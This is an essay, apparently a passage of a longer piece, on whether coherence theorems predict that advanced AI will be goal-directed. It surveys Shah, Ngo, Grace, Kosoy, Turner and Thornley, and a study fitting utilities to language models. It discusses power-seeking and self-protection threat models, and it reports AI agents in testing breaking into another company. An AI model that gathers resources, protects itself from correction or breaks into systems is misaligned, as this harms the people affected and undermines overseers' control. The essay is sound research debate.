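Kennaway's opponent expected that giving simpler utility functions more weight would favor purposeful ones. He had in mind the universal prior, which halves a function's weight for every extra binary digit in the shortest program that computes it. A function that needs 20 more digits than another gets about a millionth of the other's weight.

Shah's own view of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, that it shows how to describe choices compactly, gives this idea some support. To record what an agent would choose from every pair of ten outcomes, we need 45 entries, but if its choices are transitive, a ranking with ten entries is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, but if the agent obeys the axioms, we can work out its preference between any two of them from ten numbers. Because those numbers can be anything, Shah doesn't think we can infer from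 the theorem what an agent will want.

The history-matching function doesn't shorten the description of the trader's behavior. If he answers ten offers, his policy is a list of ten answers, while his utility function covers 1,024 histories. We can write the function as a program instead of a table, but the program has to contain his policy. By contrast, a table of a chess engine's moves in every position would be astronomically long, but the rules of chess, a search method and the goal of winning fit into a fairly short program.

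We might count an agent as having a utility function only when assigning it one makes its policy shorter to describe. This would exclude almost every policy, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one policy in a thousand can have a description more than ten digits shorter than a plain list of its actions. But a short description needn't involve a purpose. For example, "always turn left" and "repeat the last thing you did" are both very short.

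Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't use simplicity to decide which short descriptions to take seriously. They split an account of an agent into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An account fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces the agent's policy. If we allow every planner, any reward function fits any agent, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that agent's policy.

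One would hope that simplicity rules out such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three that it doesn't:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces its policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

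Take the shortest account that fits the agent, sensible or not. Running its planner on its reward function gives us the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three accounts above. Each of them is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest account there is. (How many lines depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that makes a sensible account extremely short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which these basic operations are easy to write.)

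A similar argument shows that we can reverse any account without making it much longer. Suppose a chess novice wants to win and plays the moves that look best to her. We could also say that she wants to lose and plays the moves that look worst for losing. The two accounts predict the same moves and are about equally long, but a friend who wanted to help her would have to do opposite things depending on which one was true.

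Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts of people are longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and which acts are mistakes, and the policy itself contains neither. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which acts are mistakes. Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about the Allais choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

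The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for the chess engine, whose search method and goal may well be the shortest account of its policy. Even then, the degenerate accounts are only slightly longer. Kennaway's opponent has a better case if he fixes the planner and assumes that the agent maximises perfectly. A program that rewards whatever a perfect chess player does would presumably have to work out which moves lead to a win, so it would contain the goal of winning and something more. But the dieter who eats the cake and regrets it doesn't maximise perfectly. With the planner fixed, we would need a utility function on which he wanted every one of his lapses.

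People nevertheless work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that we can't have learned all of these assumptions from behaviour.

### Scoring how well a utility function predicts

We can also allow for mistakes by asking how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour instead of whether it fits exactly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

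Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how directed it is towards getting cheese, we first need to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success a mouse could have, and for each level they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. Such a policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

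exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β is 0 for a mouse that wanders at random and grows as the mouse gets more reliable. They choose the β that predicts the real mouse best, which here gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability this assigns to what the mouse does is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

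We can calculate the same score for other mice, and for the goal of ending up at the left end of the corridor.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting cheese | Score for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

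A mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score instead. The score stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by 2 or add 10 to them, and it is 0 for any goal the mouse can't affect.

So the measure does rule out cheese as the goal of the mouse that always goes left, even though that mouse gets cheese half the time. But someone has to choose which goals to score. If we allow utility functions over complete histories, every mouse that doesn't randomise gets 0.69 for its own history-matching function. The fruit trader, who makes three yes-or-no decisions, gets the maximum of 3 × 0.69, or about 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Orseau and others, that gives simpler utility functions more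 weight and then estimates how likely it is that the system is an agent rather than a mere device. This penalises complicated history-matching functions, but the one for "always go left" is simple, so its penalty is small.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. If these goals lead to the same behaviour in the situations we have tested, they get the same goal-directedness score, and there is always a more detailed goal to consider. They add that the calculation becomes intractable when the mouse has to anticipate another mouse that is anticipating it. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits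 the system.

They seem right that the score depends on the model, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Once we decide to ask about cheese, the mouse's behaviour determines the answer. We can also answer some of their questions by delaying the cheese, replacing it with a different kind, or feeding the mouse beforehand.

Researchers have begun to do this with AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and others that measures a system's capabilities and then compares its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow, so that a weak system isn't mistaken for an unmotivated one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with standard capability tests, then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and gives it tasks with several goals. It also examines the model's internal representations, which a purely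 behavioural score doesn't measure.

### What the agent would have done

One of Shah's critics objected that the argument from histories doesn't work as well once we specify everything the agent would do, including in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation isn't vacuous in that case.

He conceded too much, because Dewey's construction already starts from the agent's whole policy. Suppose an experimenter could reset the fruit trader and repeat the offers any number of times, with different fruits, prices and orders. Dewey's history-matching function would give a utility of 1 to whatever the trader did each time.

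The extra information does exclude functions made up in hindsight. Suppose a robot turned left ten times in an empty room, and we explain this with a function that gives 1 to ten left turns and 0 to everything else. If the robot would have turned right on meeting a wall, this function doesn't fit its behavior, but another function over histories will.

To exclude the agent itself, we need choices among lotteries over fixed outcomes. Suppose the traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least must choose between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that gives him a 10% chance of Cardiff and otherwise sends him to Amsterdam. We then repeat the choice, raising the chance of Cardiff by 10 percentage points each time until it reaches 90%. If he has a strict preference in each of the nine choices, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of answers. Expected utility theory permits only ten of them,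 because if he takes one gamble, he must also take every gamble with a higher chance of Cardiff.

We can make nine more questions by replacing each option in the first nine with an even chance of that option or Amsterdam. Independence requires him to answer each new question as he answered the original. The number of possible patterns rises from 512 to 262,144, but the theory still permits only ten, or about one in 26,000.

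This works only if Amsterdam is the same outcome in all 18 questions. If each outcome includes the offer he was responding to, Amsterdam is a different outcome in each question, and the theory permits all 262,144 patterns of answers. The experimenter could then know every answer he gave or would have given and still have no grounds for calling him incoherent.

Observing an agent in several environments helps for the same reason. Suppose a mouse chooses cheese over water in one maze and water over cheese in another. Some utility function over food and drink fits its choice in each maze, but no single function fits both. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for Markov rewards, showing that some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately but not by one reward function across all of them.

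But observing an agent in more environments doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty. Suppose the traveller's 18 answers fit a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok, with Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. They fit equally well if he likes Amsterdam best and Cardiff least, and always picks the option with the lower expected utility. We can reject the second account if we assume that he chooses what he prefers. His choices can't confirm that assumption, because both accounts predict the same answer to every further question.

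## Whether coherence arguments predict how AI systems will behave

People who worry about very capable AI systems want to know how such a system would behave before anyone has built it. They can't study its choices the way we could study the traveller's answers to 18 questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, thinks coherence lets us say something about such a system's behavior in advance.

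He starts from the money pump, in which the fruit trader loses three pennies by being incoherent. Strong optimisation, such as long training, should remove losses like this when they take little computation to find. Any loss that a human can predict in advance presumably takes little computation to find. So we shouldn't expect to be able to predict how a strongly optimised agent will be incoherent, and it will look to us as if it maximises expected utility.

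The conclusion is about how coherent the agent appears to us, so the agent might still be incoherent in ways we are too slow to spot. It might also leave a fault alone because fixing it would take more resources than it would save. Yudkowsky also allows that a powerful agent might not be highly optimised.

Rohin Shah understands the argument to imply that the designers of a very intelligent system can influence its behaviour only through its utility function, because everything else is determined mathematically. Any safety proposal that did not change the utility function would then be useless. Many people fear that a powerful agent maximising a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe.

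### Shah's three agents

Shah accepts that a very intelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser, but he denies that we can infer anything about its goals from this. Every agent maximises expected utility under his formula, which rewards an agent for whatever its policy does. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them seems to be trying to achieve anything. A dealer can't exploit them either, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

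Shah argues that the twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to change it, that has no effect on its motors. This is his reply to the objection that these agents are stupid and Yudkowsky was talking about intelligent ones. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But that is a fact about the people who build robots, and it doesn't follow from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

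Shah makes a similar point about slightly wrong utility functions. Suppose a designer means to give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst this mistake can lead to is a sore toe. Mistakes about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, are much more dangerous. Someone who fears a mistake of this general kind is already assuming that the system has a particular sort of goal.

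In a later comment, Shah asked what the theorem could contribute if the machine could predict everything with certainty. The machine would presumably be no less dangerous. But it wouldn't need to consider lotteries, so continuity and independence would hardly matter, leaving mainly a transitive ordering of outcomes (if it chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C). It's hard to see how that implies the machine will take over the world.

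Shah expects people to build AI systems that have goals, and he doesn't claim that AI systems will be harmless. He also expects a system with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, since any function people can write down must be fairly simple. He argues that these expectations rest on intuitions about machines and their makers rather than on coherence arguments. For example, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* makes the well-known argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and their utility functions, but Shah points out that it assumes from the start that the systems have goals.

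A reviewer replied that the term "coherence arguments" also covers looser claims, such as that no sensible agent will hand over unlimited money for nothing, and that these claims suggest some goal-directedness. Shah answered that the claim about money isn't a theorem. An agent might give its money away because it thinks the recipient would use it better, or because it values the recipient's happiness.

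### The traveller who goes in a circle

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, looked for a definition of coherence that would make Yudkowsky's prediction meaningful. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he explains that the usual definition doesn't work because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, among mutually exclusive outcomes. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what an agent does over time, so we have to decide what counts as an outcome of all those actions.

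Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky uses this kind of journey to illustrate incoherence.

If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories in which she goes round in a circle, and nobody could observe an incoherent agent.

If the outcomes are world-states, each one has a fixed utility, and a coherent agent acts to collect as much utility as it can over time. Suppose the traveller makes one leg a day, a day is worth 3 to her in San Francisco, 2 in San Jose and 1 in Berkeley, and losing $50 lowers her utility by 0.5. Circling through the cities gives her an average of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 a day, but staying in San Francisco would give her 3. As long as she values money, no utility function over world-states fits her behaviour, because the average of the three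 cities can't be higher than the best of them and she also pays the fares.

This definition makes incoherence possible, but it also rules out some reasonable aims. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell whether she had succeeded from the state of the world at a single moment, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks most people care about histories to some extent, since they follow moral rules about how to act as well as caring about results.

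He also noticed that the traveller never returns to exactly the state she started in. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the trip. If this is a new world-state, it may have a different utility from the one she left, and her journey is not a cycle. No axiom requires us to ignore such differences, though we ordinarily do. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think she has changed her mind or doesn't know what she wants, and we don't treat an ice cream with the memory of having refused one as a different thing. But we shouldn't ignore the traveller's memory if she went to Berkeley to find out whether she would like to live there, because what she remembers may be worth far more to her than the fares.

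Ngo later found two more ways the traveller could be maximizing expected utility. She might be indifferent between all world-states, however much money she has in them, so that her utility function gives them all the same number. Or she might have strange beliefs, such as being almost certain that a benefactor will eventually give a fortune to whoever keeps making the round trip. Each unrewarded trip should reduce her confidence, but we only see a limited number of trips, and she could have been confident enough at the start to justify all of them. Requiring reasonable beliefs would exclude this second case, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

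Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgment. He has since said he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, but he stands by the broad point.

### Outcomes that someone might care about

Some of Ngo's readers tried to find a better list of outcomes. One suggested treating histories as the same outcome whenever no optimisation process in our part of the universe would be likely to distinguish them. For example, nobody trains robots to twitch in one particular random sequence, so histories in which a robot twitches in different random sequences count as one outcome. A utility function over these outcomes can't favour the sequence the robot actually follows, so Shah's formula can't be used.

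This gives the theorem something to exclude, much as Broome's justifiers do, except that we look to the processes that shape agents instead of a theory of what is good. That seems better for prediction, because we can investigate how a company trains its systems. Ngo replied that if we rely on facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't add much. I think they add a little. If we know that a system's training rewards profit, we still need an argument to show that the system won't pay $13 for something in the morning and sell it for $10 in the afternoon.

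Another defender argued that Ngo's world-states are more restrictive than the argument needs. An agent can care about several future moments, or a long stretch of the future, and still have reason not to waste resources. The author who wants her book to be read for a thousand years would be foolish to spend her publicity budget on travelling in circles. The argument begins to fail only when an agent cares more about its immediate actions, for their own sake, than about what comes later. This reply addresses the book example, but it excludes the twitching robot only by assuming that we won't encounter agents like it.

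Alex Turner, an AI researcher, studied a question related to how likely we are to meet them. He chose reward functions at random and asked what the best policy tends to do. He proved that, for most reward functions over world-states, a sufficiently far-sighted agent steers towards positions from which it can reach more final states. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and then press one of three buttons. Behind the left door all three buttons lead to the same state, while behind the right door each leads to a different one.

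| What the utilities attach to | Possible outcomes on the left | Possible outcomes on the right | Chance that the best outcome is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final world-states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Complete histories, including the button pressed | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

If we draw a utility for each outcome at random from the same continuous distribution, every outcome is equally likely to be the best. If outcomes are world-states, the robot will usually keep its options open by going right. If they are histories, it has no such tendency, because pressing a useless button produces a new history just as pressing a useful one does. So we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can say even what most maximisers would do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had earlier given a different formal argument that agents will gather resources, but it assumes that additional resources let the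 agent do strictly better by its own utility function, which isn't true of the twitching robot.

### Coherence as a pressure

In her March 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. But she thinks Shah's conclusion doesn't follow, because coherence could make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and because an agent can look coherent from outside and still be in conflict inside.

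She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the $5 one. A utility function over histories could fit these purchases, since the program might like agreeing to things. But if the program really has separate preferences for gym membership, better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money that it was trying to save. The program may have reason to change, its makers certainly do, and a competing program without the fault has an advantage.

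To show that the internal difference is real, Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple are enjoying sitting in their car, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace also guesses that an agent under pressure to become coherent will end up wanting much the same things as before, but will waste less in getting them. Suppose an agent sometimes gives at most ten blue balls for a red one and at other times gives fifteen. She thinks that if it becomes coherent, it will more likely settle on about twelve than develop a taste for the exact sequence of trades it has been making, or for something unrelated. She compares the incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans, each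 undoing some of the last one's work. Becoming coherent should therefore usually make an agent more goal-directed in Shah's sense too.

An incoherent agent may not see the matter this way. The fruit trader can become coherent by giving up any one of his three preferences, but his favourite fruit will depend on which one he gives up. It will be a banana if he stops preferring an apple to a banana, a cherry if he stops preferring a banana to a cherry, and an apple if he stops preferring a cherry to an apple. Because he currently ranks the fruits in a circle, he can't use his current preferences to choose among these changes. He can still see that any of them would save him pennies, which may be enough for Grace's argument.

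Another objection is that Grace needs a way to identify an agent's real preferences. She suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. One critic replied that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah can offer his function again. The example of the parked cars suggests an answer, since we could find out about the couple's quarrel by listening to them. Whether anyone can do the same for an AI system depends on how well researchers can interpret what happens inside it.

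Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and she notes that human beings still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent and faces no such pressure from within, though an owner who dislikes paying more on Tuesdays may change it. The argument may not apply to a system that has no preferences at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from April 2021, likewise concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour but that the two seem likely to increase together.

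### Kosoy's conditional

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. As Kosoy reads him, Yudkowsky claimed that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility theory is the right mathematics for studying it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to this claim, because it is not goal-directed.

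But Kosoy also agreed with Shah that the conclusion is empty unless we restrict the utility function. Kosoy concluded that the assumptions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem are too weak for studying goal-directed behaviour, and that researchers should look for better ones. One attempt is the set of restrictions on rewards that Bowling and colleagues proved equivalent to a fifth axiom, though these still allow the fruit trader.

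The two disagreed more about whether useful AI systems could do without goals. Kosoy argued that people may need powerful systems that make long-term plans, if only to defend themselves against other people's badly designed ones, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans well without trying to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a map it is given, whereas a system that builds its own sophisticated model of the world would discover that resources are useful for nearly any plan. Kosoy added that having a human carry out the plan wouldn't help much if the human couldn't understand it.

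Shah wasn't persuaded that an ability to plan implies a goal, but he said he had become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems. When he wrote his essay, he had doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, would lead to very general AI. He now thought this was more likely, and that systems trained this way were likely to have goals. He had changed his mind because of what he had learned about how people would probably build the systems, not because of the theorem.

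### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky answered Shah in a 2026 comment beneath the essay. He thought the objection had missed how the argument works. Trainers usually grade an AI system on later outcomes, and a strategy that goes round in circles gets a worse grade than one that doesn't. Evolution does something similar to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they rank the things they want. Although a sceptic can always imagine a system that puts infinite value on a history of circular trades, Yudkowsky argued that training would eliminate that preference long before anyone deployed the system. As evidence, he cited the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He thought agents preoccupied with arbitrary histories could not have done this.

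A respondent said that the argument has two parts, and that Yudkowsky had just supplied the one Shah found missing. The first part is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in alarming ways, such as gathering resources. Coherence belongs to the second part. A perfectly competent agent whose only desire was to act at random without looking ahead would satisfy that desire completely without behaving alarmingly. The respondent thought that training on later results is a good reason to believe the first part, and expected powerful systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But that reason might not hold if companies trained their systems differently.

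This seems right to me, and it also shows which preferences training can remove. Suppose we grade the fruit trader on the fruit and money he has at the end of the day. Trading in a circle costs him three pennies, so training will discourage it. If the dealer stops charging for swaps, circling no longer lowers his grade, so training won't discourage it. Training on a short task also can't show what the trader would do if circling became expensive only after a year. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to waste that the trainers measure, in situations like those the system was trained on.

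The respondent illustrated the first part with a school class that runs a pretend stock market. The pupils want share prices to match their favourite funny numbers, such as 67, and don't care how much play money they finish with. A coherence theorem about making money would predict their trades badly, and anyone who did want money would find many easy profits.

Another commenter said this could not last, because pupils who push prices to $67 would run out of money. After that, the trades would come from pupils whose methods were more coherent, even if none of them had set out to be. Suppose each pupil starts with $1,000, and a share will pay $40 at the end of term. A pupil who keeps buying at $67 can afford 14 shares, which cost her $938 and will pay back $560. Classmates who sell to her gain what she loses, which gives them more influence over the price.

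The rebuttal works for this market because the pupils need money to move prices and nobody gives them more. If the teacher hands everyone another $1,000 before each lesson, the pranksters can go on indefinitely. Together, the example and the rebuttal support a claim like Grace's, that an agent faces pressure to be coherent about a resource when losing it takes away the agent's ability to act or leads someone to modify the agent. The respondent added that people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about whether the system cares about outcomes, so an argument that assumes it does will convince few of them.

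The participants disagreed partly because they used "coherence arguments" to mean different things. Some used it for the whole case, including the claims about training and competition. Shah's title looks false under that usage, since the whole case does give some reason to expect goals. Others used it only for the step from having preferences to having consistent ones, which makes his title true.

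### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a list of outcomes. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), he argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had. The representation theorems assume completeness, and he thinks an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be safe from exploitation.

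Jane has no preference between becoming a singer and becoming an astronaut, and a $100 bonus for singing doesn't change that. Suppose she has a place as a singer with the bonus, and a dealer offers to exchange it for a place as an astronaut. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The dealer then offers a place as a singer without the bonus, and she may accept again for the same reason, which leaves her where she started but without the $100.

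Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Jane gave up singing with the bonus, so she must refuse singing without it, and she stays an astronaut. She never has to decide which career is better, and the dealer can't exploit her in this way. She needs to remember what she turned down, however. Gustafsson, who thinks the money pump for completeness succeeds, would say that options she no longer has shouldn't affect what it is rational for her to choose now. But if we only want to predict whether an AI system will lose money, rather than judge whether it is rational, a system that follows the rule is as safe as one that ranks everything.

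One commenter called Thornley's title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and do apply to agents that are coherent in a certain sense, and thought it reasonable to assume completeness. That assumption may be reasonable, but Yudkowsky's argument also requires training to remove gaps like Jane's, and training has nothing to correct when a gap does the agent no harm. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks that seeing how it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced systems.

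### Asking language models what they prefer

Shah's formula works because nobody has fixed the outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) fixed them before asking language models any questions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, showed a model two at a time, and asked which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because language models often favour an option for its position.

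A model may give different answers when someone repeats the question, so the researchers treated its utility for an outcome as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that it prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose x half the time.

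Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of them, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three outcomes are cyclic. The values that larger models placed on lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

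The researchers fitted the model's answers using only 1,000 numbers, an average and a spread for each of the 500 outcomes. Those outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so most patterns of answers would have fitted badly, and a good fit is therefore evidence about the model. If the researchers had treated each outcome as a different outcome depending on what the model turned down to get it, some utility function would have fitted any answers.

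A good fit still doesn't show that the model cares about the outcomes. Consider a relative of Shah's second agent, which always picks whichever option has the label "A". Because the researchers ask every question in both orders, each outcome wins exactly half the time, and a function that gives all 500 outcomes the same average fits perfectly. The fit can't tell us whether the agent is indifferent between the outcomes or hasn't taken any notice of them. (The test for cycles does help here. If we treat each tie as a coin toss, this agent has cycles in 25% of triples, far more than the largest models.)

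The questions also required a choice between two options, so a model with gaps in its preferences like Jane's would have had to pick one anyway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about completeness in Thornley's sense. The format of the questions may matter too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave language models survey questions about cultural values and found that their answers were highly unstable across formats. If answers about the 500 outcomes are similarly unstable, a utility function fitted to one format may be a poor predictor of answers in another.

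Even if the fitted utilities are stable, they don't confirm Yudkowsky's explanation. He predicts coherence because incoherence wastes resources, but a language model loses nothing by giving cyclic answers to hypothetical questions. Larger models may rank outcomes more consistently just because they have learned more about how people rank them. One could test the explanation by training one of two copies of a model on tasks in which circular trades lower its score, then comparing how often each copy forms cycles over outcomes that weren't in the training tasks.
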